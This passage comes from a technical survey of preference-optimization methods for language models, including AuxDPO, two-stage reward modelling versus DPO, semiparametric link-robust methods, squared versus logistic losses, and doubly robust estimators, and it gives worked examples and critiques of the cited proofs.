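−log σ( βΔ_θ + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l) ), with the average of δs held at zero.

The auxiliary variables can account for the part of r\* that the policy class can't express, but the constraint stops them from accounting for the part that determines the step. The paper proves that for large β the minimizer is close to the result of ideal two-stage training.

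In the three-response tests, AuxDPO returned θ = −0.50 and a value of 1.20 with both sets of counts. This removed the dependence on the counts, but the local approximation that AuxDPO uses still introduced an error. At β = 1, the exact penalized optimum is close to −1 and has a value of 1.42.

The proof also assumes that the data determine the whole reward. If the data compare only responses 1 and 3, every θ can fit the labels perfectly with a suitable δ. In that case, DPO returns a definite but bad answer, whereas AuxDPO's loss has no unique minimizer.

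The theorem also doesn't cover the procedure AuxDPO uses for large models, which replaces the constraint with a soft penalty computed on each batch and adds a term that keeps δ away from zero. The exact constraint gives one equation for each trainable parameter, while there are two auxiliary variables for each labelled pair. Gopalan and colleagues note that parameters typically far outnumber pairs. If the gradients s of the sampled responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies all the equations, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO.

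### The language-model tests

Gopalan and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each. They trained it on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, for the out-of-domain test, and on 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions for the in-domain test. Each in-domain training pair had the correct answer as the winner and a wrong one as the loser. IPO and DPOP are variants of DPO.

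| Method | Accuracy, out-of-domain | Accuracy, in-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

They also measured how often each tuned model gave a higher probability to the better of two supplied responses. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was also significant when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where the theory predicts a restricted class should do the most damage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

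These are substantial gains in accuracy, but policies with the same ranking accuracy can have very different regret, just as with reward models. In the three-response class, all policies with negative θ rank two of the three pairs correctly, but their regret ranges from 0 at θ = −1 to almost 0.42 near θ = 0.

The accuracy of generated answers is closer to a policy's value, because it is the expected reward when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A difference in accuracy between two methods is therefore a difference in regret for that reward. But UltraFeedback's labels reflect general response quality, so the out-of-domain test is weak evidence about regret under the reward behind the labels. The in-domain labels always favour the correct answer, which no finite Bradley–Terry reward would produce, so the projection theorem doesn't strictly apply.

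The comparison also omits two-stage training, the procedure AuxDPO is meant to approximate. The results are stronger evidence that AuxDPO works in practice than that the explanation for its success is correct. The auxiliary variables might help for another reason, such as absorbing mislabelled pairs.

### When the two routes coincide

A separate reward model makes no difference if it can express exactly the same rewards as the policy class. Shi and colleagues prove this even when both classes are too small to contain the truth. Assuming that the fitted reward is unique, the argument has three steps:

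1. Reward-model training and DPO minimize the same loss over the same set of rewards, so they find the same reward.
2. This reward is the implicit reward of DPO's policy, so by the exponential formula that policy is the best of any kind under it.
3. The policy belongs to the class, so the second stage of training returns it.

For example, take a reward model that can only give the three responses scores of the form a, −a and 0. From comparisons of responses 1 and 3, it learns 1, −1 and 0. With β = 2, the second stage then returns θ = 0.5, the same poor result as DPO. Two-stage training avoids DPO's projection only if its reward model can represent rewards that the policy class can't.

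Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove the same kind of equivalence for finite datasets. They need only matching classes and exact optimization when there is no reference policy. When there is one, they also assume that the class contains the policy that minimizes the DPO loss over all policies. They need this because their reward class consists of policies' log-probabilities, log π. Shi and colleagues use β log(π/π_ref), which already accounts for the reference policy, so they don't need the assumption.

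The reward and policy classes are unlikely to match exactly in practice. Shi and colleagues mention a well-known system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Even when the networks are the same size, a reward model takes the whole response as input and outputs one number, whereas a policy's implicit reward must be computed from the probabilities of individual tokens.

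### When a separate reward model helps

If the classes differ, the result depends on which one is too small. Shi and colleagues compare the penalized values that the two routes reach with unlimited data and exact optimization, using pairs drawn from the reference policy.

| Reward-model class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains r\* | Contains π\* | Both routes reach π\* |
| Contains r\* | Too small | Two-stage training reaches the best policy in the class; DPO ties or does worse |
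| Too small | Contains π\* | DPO reaches π\*; two-stage training ties or does worse |
| Too small | Too small | The routes tie if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

Their example of a policy class that is too small uses the same class as before, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The third response is now the worst, and moving θ in either direction makes it rarer. But the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2 always move in opposite directions, so with equal counts DPO chooses θ = 0 for every β. At β = 0.1, with θ limited to between −1 and 1, the best penalized value is 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO. Online DPO, which collects new pairs from the current policy, fails in the same way.

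Gopalan and colleagues call this example degenerate because of its symmetry. The symmetry also gives the penalized value in two-stage training zero slope at θ = 0, so gradient ascent started exactly there wouldn't move either. The guarantee for the second stage therefore depends on finding the true maximum.

When a reward model supplies the labels, the trainer can optimize its scores directly without fitting another reward model. If the optimizer succeeds, this gives the best policy in the class according to those scores, and DPO can at most match it. By this measure, converting the scores into winners and losers is a disadvantage whenever the policy class is too small. DPO may still be preferable because its training takes less compute and is more stable. It could also have lower true regret by chance, since the reward model's errors affect the two policies differently.

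Shi and colleagues tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large, using another model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weak and when both were. The first two results agree with the theory, which allows either outcome when both are weak. The models are small, and each experiment used only three random seeds.

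### Limited data and simpler rewards

With limited data, a reward model can help even if both classes contain the right answer. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. Apart from the cost of the KL penalty, they bound the shortfall by terms of order

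- √(d_R/n) for two-stage training
- d_P/(βn) for DPO.

A reward with few features therefore favours two-stage training. If both dimensions are 1,000 and β = 0.1, DPO's term is smaller above about 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

If the true reward isn't linear in the features, two-stage training has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's additional term is β times the KL divergence from the best policy in the class to π\*. Nika and colleagues conclude that a suitable choice of β can control this term, but this holds only if the policy class is rich enough. The term is the approximation gap under the penalty. In the three-response class, it rises from 0.11 at β = 2 towards 0.58 as β goes to zero, because π\* moves further from the policies in the class.

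Shi and colleagues trace a second inefficiency to how a policy generates text. To choose the first token well, a policy must account for the rewards of the continuations that the reference policy would probably generate, while a reward model only has to score the finished response. Learning the policy can therefore be complicated even when the reward is simple.

One constructed task has two-token responses, and only k of d features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model that searches over small sets of features has a squared error of order k log(d)/n, while any estimator for the DPO model has an error of at least order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000. The lower bound requires n to be at least around d², or a million comparisons. A computationally efficient version of the reward estimator is only guaranteed an error of order √(k log(d)/n),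 which is weaker than d/n at that sample size. The advantage is therefore proven only for the first reward estimator, which may be too slow to use. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, though, ordinary reward models learned preferences more accurately than DPO, especially with less data.

Swamy and colleagues studied the same question by training models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. They started the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint and trained both on the same comparisons. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of data, and the choice of optimizer can't explain the gap because both routes used DPO.

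Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning the reward takes fewer comparisons. Several results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many samples about as well as larger ones did. The advantage of two-stage training shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long. It disappeared when the reward measured word overlap with a reference summary, because a model that has learned the reference well enough to predict the overlap could also generate it.

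This explanation and the projection argument differ on what happens with unlimited data. If the only advantage of reward models is that they learn faster, DPO should eventually catch up, but if the policy class is too small, the gap can remain forever. A roughly constant gap over the available range of data is consistent with both. Swamy and colleagues infer that their dataset is still far too small for DPO to catch up, but a restricted class could produce the same result. The two-word test is also ambiguous, because a policy that writes only two words has less to anticipate and may be closer to containing π\*.

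## Choosing the loss and the link between rewards and preferences

DPO can learn the wrong policy if its link function is wrong, even when the policy class contains every possible policy. Its loss uses the logistic curve to convert win rates into reward differences. If labellers' preferences follow another curve, the converted differences are wrong, and more labels reduce the noise in them but not this error.

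Suppose a labeller adds a bonus of 1.5 to one of the two responses, chosen by a coin flip, and then compares the totals with some logistic noise. A response whose reward is higher by u wins with probability

Φ(u) = ½ σ(4(u − 1.5)) + ½ σ(4(u + 1.5)).

A response that is better by 1 wins only 56% of comparisons, one better by 1.5 wins 75%, and one better by 2 wins 94%. With β = 1, DPO converts these win rates into reward differences of 0.24, 1.10 and 2.76. In an example with four responses, the data compare A with B, B with D, and A with C.

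| Response | True reward | Reward fitted by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| D | 2 | 0.48 |

DPO ranks C above D, although D is better. D is 2 above A, in two steps of 1 that each convert to 0.24, for a total of 0.48. C is 1.5 above A in a single step, which converts to more than 0.48. An unrestricted policy matches all three win rates exactly, so the loss does not reveal the error.

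With a uniform reference policy and a KL divergence of at most 0.2, the best policy has a value of 1.56. The policy from DPO's rewards, rescaled to the same divergence, has a value of 1.37, and the reference policy has 1.13. If the data compared all six pairs equally often, DPO would also reach about 1.56, because it would rank the responses by average win rate, which gives the right order under any increasing link. In this example, the wrong link lowers the value because DPO has to infer the comparison of C and D from other pairs.

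### A single index with an unknown link

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Nathan Kallus replaces the logistic curve with an unknown increasing function Φ. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most κ, the divergence budget. The paper also covers other divergences. If always giving the best response would exceed the budget, the optimal policy π\* has the same exponential form as under a KL penalty, with the weight β\* set so that the policy's average KL divergence equals κ. In the four-response example, β\* is 0.98.

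Write h_θ(x, y) for log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and define the index of a pair as the difference

t_θ = h_θ(x, y₁) − h_θ(x, y₀).

If the class contains π\*, at some parameter θ\*, then the difference in true reward within a pair is β\* t_θ\*, as in the derivation of DPO, so

P(y₁ beats y₀ | x) = Φ(β\* t_θ\*) = Ψ(t_θ\*).

The new unknown function Ψ absorbs the factor β\*. The prompt and the two responses affect the preference probability only through t, which the policy determines. Econometricians call this a single-index model, and since the 1980s they have studied how to fit one without knowing Ψ. They usually wanted to estimate the parameters, while Kallus needs only the policy.

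### Scale, shifts and the third response

When the link is unknown, the labels don't determine the scale of the index, because doubling t and stretching Ψ to match predicts the same labels. With a fixed budget, this scale doesn't affect the policy. If the fitted rewards in the four-response example were 0, 2, 3 and 4, the weight that uses the full budget of 0.2 would double from 0.98 to 1.96, but the policy would not change. As before, adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the policy either.

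Other changes to the index do matter. Suppose every prompt has only two responses, and the better one wins 70% of the time on one prompt and 90% on another. The reward gap is larger on the second prompt, but without a known link between rewards and preferences, it could be 1.1 times as large or ten times as large. The best way to divide the budget between the two prompts depends on this ratio.

Comparisons among three responses to one prompt can show how win rates relate to reward gaps. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The reward gaps from A to B and from B to C are equal, and they add up to the gap from A to C. A 90% win rate therefore corresponds to twice the reward gap of a 70% win rate, on this prompt and on every other prompt with the same link.

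The general argument works in the same way. If two indices explain the labels equally well, an increasing function m converts gaps in one into gaps in the other. Because gaps add up, m(u + v) must equal m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. The proof requires prompts and responses with gaps of every size in the relevant range. The three comparisons in the four-response example are far too few for this, and no method could learn from them alone that D is better than C. Adding comparisons of A and D would show that it is, because D beats A 94% of the time and C beats A only 75%.

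All this requires the link between rewards and preferences to be the same on every prompt. If labellers are noisier on mathematics than on small talk, a 70% win rate on a mathematics prompt can reflect a larger reward gap than a 90% win rate on small talk. Kallus notes that if we assume only that the better response wins more than half the time, we can generally learn from the labels which response is better but not by how much.

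### From index error to regret

Let ρ(h_θ) be the root-mean-square distance between h_θ and h_θ\* under the reference policy, after choosing the best positive scale and the best shift for each prompt. Kallus states that if each policy is rescaled to spend exactly κ, then

‖π_θ − π\*‖₁ ≤ C ρ(h_θ)

for some constant C. The last step of the printed proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. It replaces the error at the scale that meets the budget with the error at the best scale, which is smaller. For the KL divergence, the result still holds with a larger constant. An index close to the true one at its best scale already spends nearly κ there, so meeting the budget takes only a small further rescaling.

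The norm in the theorem weights each response by its reference probability, but the proof also covers the unweighted distance, which is the sum of |π_θ(y|x) − π\*(y|x)| over responses, averaged over prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and R, moving a probability of p from one response to another changes the value by at most Rp and the distance by 2p. The regret against π\* is therefore at most R/2 times the distance, and so at most ½RCρ.

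This conversion is loose, because both policies spend the same budget. A policy's penalized value falls short of the optimum by β\* KL(π_θ ‖ π\*), as the derivation of the exponential formula showed. With equal penalties on both sides, the whole shortfall is in reward:

J(π\*) − J(π_θ) = β\* E[ KL(π_θ ‖ π\*) ].

For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of ρ, so an index error ten times smaller gives a regret about a hundred times smaller. In the four-response example, DPO's policy is a distance of 0.58 from the best one. The linear bound on regret is 0.58, and the actual regret is 0.19.

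In practice, the trainer has to find the right scale by measuring the divergence on a sample of m prompts, which adds an error of order √(log m/m) to the policy. This error reduces reward in direct proportion, since a policy that diverges less than the limit allows earns less reward than it could. But measuring the divergence requires only prompts, not labels.

The assumptions are restrictive for a language model. The theorem requires a finite set of responses, each with a reference probability of either zero or at least ε, and the constant C can depend on ε. As with the bounds for treatment rules, ε is vanishingly small for whole responses unless the sampler excludes rare tokens. Even when the link is unknown, the class must also contain π\*, and the previous section showed that this is a serious restriction.

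### Three estimators

Kallus adapts three methods from econometrics. All three search over policies, and they differ in how they handle the link.

For each candidate policy, Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds the non-decreasing link that best fits the labels. It then picks the policy with the highest resulting likelihood. Fitting the link is easy. The algorithm sorts the pairs by their index and averages neighbouring win rates wherever they are out of order, so 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.3, 0.55 and 0.55. The policy is harder to fit, because a small change in θ can reorder the pairs and make the likelihood jump.

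Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) replaces the best monotone link with a smoothed average of the labels at each value of the index. An error in this average affects the policy only through the square of the error. With m labels, the smoothing error is of order m^(−1/3), so its square is of order m^(−2/3), which is smaller than the usual 1/√m. For 1,000 labels, m^(−2/3) is about 0.01 and 1/√m is about 0.03. Because the smoothed link doesn't have to be increasing, an index with the wrong sign fits just as well, and the trainer has to correct the sign afterwards.

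Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the link by maximizing the probability that a randomly chosen pair whose first response was preferred has a higher index than a randomly chosen pair whose second response was preferred. This works because the best ranking is the same for any increasing link.

| Estimator | Fitted besides the policy | Bound on index error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | The best non-decreasing link for each policy | Goes to zero, at no proven rate | Rough loss surface |
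| OSPO | A smoothed win rate for each policy | √(v log n/n) | Smoothing width, sign correction, stronger conditions |
| RSPO | Nothing | √(v log n/n) | About n² comparisons between pairs |

Here v measures the complexity of the class, as the VC dimension did for treatment rules. Squaring these bounds gives a regret of order v log(n)/n once the budget is met. For richer classes the two rates can differ. In one case Kallus works out, the error falls like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving it would take 16 times as many labels with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO.

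### DPO on pairs of pairs

RSPO's objective counts correct rankings, so it has no useful gradient. Kallus replaces the count with a logistic loss and calls the result pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO). If s_i is the index of labelled pair i, winner minus loser, the loss is

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j))).

Ordinary DPO has one loss term, log(1 + exp(−s_i)), for each pair. A batch of B labelled pairs gives B² terms, with almost no extra computation because the log-probabilities are the same.

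The replacement brings the logistic link back. For two pairs with win rates p and p′, the term for the sum of their indices is lowest when that sum equals log(p/(1 − p)) + log(p′/(1 − p′)), and the term for the difference is lowest when it equals the difference of the same log-odds. If some policy has an index equal to the log-odds of every pair in the data, it minimizes both PoP-DPO and DPO. PoP-DPO therefore also ranks C above D on the three comparisons in the four-response example. The two methods can differ only when no policy matches all the log-odds, in which case they trade off the mismatches differently. RSPO's rate applies to the ranking count, not to this loss.

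### Tests with simulated links

Kallus first tested the methods on an artificial problem. Each prompt was a vector of 20 random numbers with ten possible responses, and the reference policy was uniform. Both the policy that defined the true reward and the trained policies were networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, so the policy class contained the optimal policy. The labels came from the coin-flip link above, with a bonus s between 0 and 1.5, where s = 0 gives a logistic link. Each method learned from 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

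At a KL budget of 0.2, all the methods did well with s = 0. As s grew, the average rewards of DPO and PoP-DPO fell, though PoP-DPO's fell somewhat less for small s. PSPO's average reward was lower than the others' at s = 0 but stayed nearly level. OSPO was best for every s, including s = 0, where DPO uses the correct link. Kallus presents these results as curves, not in a table.

The language-model test used Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The reference policy generated two responses of up to 128 tokens for each prompt. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the ground truth, and Kallus scaled its score differences to a standard deviation of 1 before drawing the labels. He trained a small adapter for 100 steps with each method and compared the methods at a budget of 0.5. They again performed similarly with a logistic link, and DPO fell behind as s grew. PSPO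 and OSPO were noisier than in the artificial problem. Kallus favours PoP-DPO as a compromise between simplicity and robustness.

This evidence is weak because there were only four repetitions. The size of the link error is also unclear. The main text describes the same link as before, but the formula in the appendix leaves out the factor of 4 and mentions a temperature without giving its value. Without that factor, at s = 1.5, reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 have log-odds of 0.62, 1.37 and 2.23, which are roughly linear in the gap. DPO's link would then be nearly correct up to scale, and something else would have to explain most of its decline.

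The test also rescaled each policy by mixing the reference and trained models' scores for every next token. Kallus treats this as exact, but for whole responses it is an approximation, because the normalizing factor at each token depends on the text so far. The experiments show that a sufficiently distorted link can hurt DPO, but because the labels were simulated, they don't show whether people's preferences follow such a link.

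### What the squared loss aims at

The choice of loss is tied to the choice of link. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse a family of methods that minimize the average of some loss ℓ(z), where z is the margin

z = log[π(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x)].

The base policy μ can be the reference policy or 1 for every response. DPO and IPO, a variant from 2024, both use the reference policy. DPO uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−βz)), and IPO uses the squared loss (βz − 1)².

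Agarwal and colleagues measure performance against a benchmark policy, a policy in the class that minimizes the expected loss on every pair separately. This requirement is stricter than the one for the pseudo-true parameter, which minimizes only the average over pairs. If a benchmark exists, it doesn't depend on how often the data contain each pair. For the logistic loss with Bradley–Terry labels and μ = π_ref, the benchmark is the penalized optimum.

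For the squared loss, the best margin on a pair with win rate p is (2p − 1)/β. With Bradley–Terry labels and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, 2p − 1 is 0.46 for each neighbouring pair and 0.76 for the outer pair. A policy's margin on the outer pair must equal the sum of its margins on the neighbouring pairs, but 0.46 + 0.46 is 0.92, so no policy of any kind is a benchmark. In general, a benchmark exists only if win rates are linear in the reward difference, which is impossible for large differences because probabilities can't exceed 1. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this linear model is less realistic than Bradley–Terry, and their conference version adds a bound for benchmarks that hold only approximately.

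The squared loss still has a definite target when no benchmark exists. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that IPO's optimum has a closed form, whereas DPO's generally has only an implicit one. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, and the policy may be any distribution, setting the derivative of the expected squared loss to zero gives

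π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(2W(y)/β),

where W(y) is the average win rate of y against the sampled responses. When those responses come from the reference policy, W is the quantity that total preference averages, so IPO maximizes total preference with a KL penalty of weight β/2. It needs no link function for this.

In the four-response example with uniform sampling, W is 0.31, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.63 for A to D. The order is right, and at a budget of 0.2 the value is 1.56, almost the best possible. But if nearly all the sampled responses were D, W would be 0.06, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.50, and the policy would barely distinguish between B, C and D.

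### The bound and the curvature argument

Suppose a benchmark π\* exists and a learned policy's expected loss exceeds the benchmark's by ε. Up to constants, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

E[ KL(π\* ‖ π) ] ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½ e^R · Cε/c.

Here c is the curvature of the loss, C measures coverage, and R limits the size of the margins. The proof first uses the curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small average error in the margins over the data. Coverage then limits the error on the responses that π\* would give, and the exponential factor comes from converting errors in log-probabilities into errors in probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret against π\* is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1.

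The argument for the squared loss is that its curvature is the same at every margin, while the logistic loss flattens out as the margin grows. With β = 1, the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. At large margins, the same excess loss therefore allows a much larger error with the logistic loss than with the squared loss.

Comparing the two bounds doesn't compare regret, because they measure distances to different policies, and with three or more responses the conditions for both benchmarks usually can't hold for the same labels. A policy can be very close to the squared-loss benchmark and still have substantial regret under the true reward. Low loss also guarantees little without the other conditions. Agarwal and colleagues note that a policy may order every pair correctly while giving both responses almost equal probability. *Mind the Gap*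 proves that a neural network can appear optimal on a loss such as DPO's and still rank responses incorrectly, because the differences between its scores can become vanishingly small.

The bound is also far too large to use with either loss. Its assumptions require R to be at least four times the size of any log-probability a policy gives a response. A 30-token summary with an average token probability of 0.3 has a log-probability of −36, so R would be at least 144 and ½e^R about 10⁶².

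### The summarization experiment

Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize forum posts, with every combination of the two losses and two base policies. They tried three values of β and reported results for β = 0.1 with the logistic loss and β = 0.5 with the squared loss. Another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared the summaries with those of the initial policy.

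All four versions improved at a similar rate at first. The logistic versions peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss versions kept their gains. With the squared loss, using the reference policy as μ was consistently better than leaving it out. With the logistic loss, using the reference policy was better in a direct comparison only after about 5,000 steps, when both versions had already declined from their peaks.

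The researchers also estimated R and c at the end of training.

| Loss and base policy | Average margin | Reported curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, reference policy | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic, no reference policy | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared, reference policy | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared, no reference policy | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The reported curvatures are with respect to βz, but the bound uses the curvature with respect to z, which is β² times the reported value. β differs between the losses, so the correction changes the ratio of their curvatures. With the reference policy, the curvatures become about 0.0000066 and 0.5, and their ratio rises from 3,000 to about 76,000, which strengthens the paper's point. The average margins understate R, because R has to bound every margin.

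A simpler mechanism could explain the collapse. With one label per pair, no finite margin minimizes the logistic loss, as Fisch and colleagues showed. The squared loss is lowest at a margin of 1/β, which is 2 here, and it penalizes larger margins. During training, the logistic versions sharply reduced the probabilities of both the winning and the losing responses in the data, and so moved probability to text that no label covered. Penalizing large margins or stopping training earlier might therefore give the logistic loss much of the same protection. The experiment supports the squared loss for long training runs on data like these, but it doesn't separate the effect of curvature from that of a finite target.

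The bound favours labelling responses that the benchmark policy would give. If the data come from the reference policy, C can be as large as the greatest factor by which π\* raises a response's probability. In the earlier example of a plain and a helpful response, with β = 0.25, the helpful one rises from 20% to 93%, a factor of about 4.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest choosing the responses before training with methods from experimental design. They did not test this, since all four versions used the same comparisons.

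## Doubly robust and variance-reduced estimators

DPO and the methods of the previous section learn a policy by fitting its implicit rewards to the labels. A trainer can instead estimate each policy's performance and choose the policy with the highest estimate. Xu and colleagues do this, measuring performance by total preference, the probability that a policy's response beats one from the reference policy. Total preference depends only on win rates, so it can be defined without a reward or a link function.

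Each record in the data has a prompt, two responses Y₁ and Y₂ generated independently by the reference policy π_ref, and a label Z, which is 1 if Y₁ won and 0 if Y₂ won. The true probability that y beats y′ is g(y, y′), and the total preference of a policy π is the average of g(y, y′) with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref. Because both responses in the data come from π_ref, estimating the total preference of any other policy requires an extra model.

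### Three estimates of total preference

The direct estimate puts a fitted preference model ĝ in place of g. For each prompt, the trainer samples a response y from π and averages

½ [ ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂) ].

The importance-weighted estimate uses the labels and no preference model. It gives each recorded response the weight w(y) = π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x), where π̂_ref is the trainer's version of the reference policy. A response that π gives five times as often as the reference policy counts five times. The trainer averages

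½ [ w(Y₁) Z + w(Y₂)(1 − Z) ].

The true reference policy is often unknown because many public datasets contain responses from one or more other models. The trainer then has to fit π̂_ref to the recorded responses.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct one and uses the labels to correct it:

½ [ ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂) ] + ½ [ w(Y₁) − w(Y₂) ] · [ Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂) ].

The last bracket is the label minus its prediction. If ĝ gives Y₁ a 90% chance of winning, the bracket equals 0.1 when Y₁ wins and −0.9 when it loses.

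In the earlier example with a plain and a helpful response, the reference policy gives the helpful one 20% of the time, and the helpful one beats the plain one 73.1% of the time. A response beats a copy of itself half the time. A policy that always gives the helpful response therefore has a total preference of 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.685. The table shows each method's average estimate. The wrong preference model gives every response a 50% chance of winning. The wrong reference policy gives the helpful response 40% of the time, which lowers its weight from 5 to 2.5.

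| Models | Direct | Importance-weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.685 | 0.342 | 0.685 |
| Both wrong | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.592 |

When both models are correct, the doubly robust estimate has a variance of 0.40 per label, compared with 1.24 for the importance-weighted estimate. With 1,000 labels, the standard errors are 0.020 and 0.035. The direct estimate has a variance of only 0.004 because it omits the correction that protects the doubly robust estimate against a wrong preference model ĝ. When ĝ is correct, that correction only adds noise.

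### Why one correct model is enough

Let w be the true ratio π/π_ref and ŵ the ratio that the trainer computes with π̂_ref. Suppose also that the preference model is consistent, so that ĝ(y, y′) = 1 − ĝ(y′, y). Then:

1. The true total preference equals E[ w(Y₁) g(Y₁, Y₂) ], because weighting responses from π_ref by w has the same effect as drawing them from π.
2. The direct part of the estimate averages to E[ w(Y₁) ĝ(Y₁, Y₂) ] for the same reason.
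3. The correction averages to E[ ŵ(Y₁)(g(Y₁, Y₂) − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)) ]. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of g − ĝ, so the terms for Y₁ and Y₂ contribute equally.

Adding the direct part to the correction and subtracting the truth leaves

bias = E[ (ŵ(Y₁) − w(Y₁)) · (g(Y₁, Y₂) − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)) ].

The bias is zero if either model is correct, however wrong the other is, because a correct reference policy makes ŵ − w zero and a correct preference model makes g − ĝ zero. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is at most a constant times the product of their root-mean-square errors, so halving both errors divides this bound by four.

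The doubly robust estimator loses this protection when both models are badly wrong. If π̂_ref gave the helpful response only 5% of the time, that response's weight would be 20. With the 50% preference model, the estimate would then be 1.24, which is impossible for a probability. The direct estimate of 0.5 would be much closer to the truth.

The formula can also be wrong if ĝ violates the consistency condition. For example, if ĝ were 0 for every pair, the formula would underestimate total preference by ½ even with the right reference policy. Xu and colleagues' training algorithm avoids this problem by including each pair in both orders.

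They also prove that the estimate is efficient, meaning that its mean squared error approaches the smallest that any well-behaved estimator can reach without further assumptions. This requires both models' errors to shrink as n grows, and their product to shrink faster than 1/√n. If each error is n^(−0.3), for instance, then at n = 10,000 each is 0.063 and their product is 0.004, less than half of 1/√n. The proof assumes that the trainer fitted both models on data not used for the estimate. If no such data is available, the trainer can split the sample, fit the models on one part and estimate total preference on the other.

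### From the estimate to in-class regret

The training method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), picks the policy in the class with the highest estimated total preference minus β times its KL divergence from π̂_ref. The bound on its regret follows from the argument that regret is at most twice the largest estimation error over the class. The penalty adds at most β times the difference in divergence between the best policy and the chosen one. Up to constants, the gap in total preference to the best policy in the class is at most

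β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖ĝ − g‖,

where v measures the complexity of the class and the double bars denote root-mean-square errors.

Unlike most results for DPO, this bound doesn't require the class to contain an optimal policy of any kind. DRPO maximizes an estimate of the quantity that defines the regret, so with a small β and enough data it approaches the best policy in the class. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, DPO chose θ = 0 for every β. With the same uniform reference policy, total preference is highest at θ = 1 and θ = −1, which are also the parameters with the highest expected reward.

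The proof assumes that neither π/π_ref nor π/π̂_ref exceeds 1/ε for any policy in the class. The main theorem treats ε as fixed and omits it, but in the appendix the √(v/n) term and the product of errors are both multiplied by 1/ε, and the β term is multiplied by log(1/ε). If the ratios can reach 100 and β = 0.04, the β term alone contributes up to 0.18, on a scale where total preference can't exceed 1.

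### The bounds for PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues also bound the shortfall in expected reward when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the best possible policy, π\*. We denote the error in the reference policy by e_ref and the error in the reward model by e_r.

| Method | Bound, up to constants |
|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_ref · e_r |
| PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_r |
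| DPO | exp(−c/β) + (1/β)√(v/n) + e_ref |

In the DPO bound, c is the smallest difference, over all prompts, between the rewards of the best and second-best responses. PPO's bound includes the reward error and DPO's includes the reference error, while DRPO's includes only the product of the two. If both errors are n^(−1/4), then at n = 10,000 each is 0.1 and their product is 0.01.

The text sets β for DPO to C log(n)/c, where C is a constant, but this seems to be inverted. With c = C = 1 and n = 10,000, it gives β = 9.2, and the term exp(−c/β) hardly shrinks, to 0.90. The argument works with β = c/(C log n), which gives β = 0.11 and reduces the term to 0.0001, while the factor 1/β only adds a logarithm to the √(v/n) term. The stated final rate follows from this smaller β.

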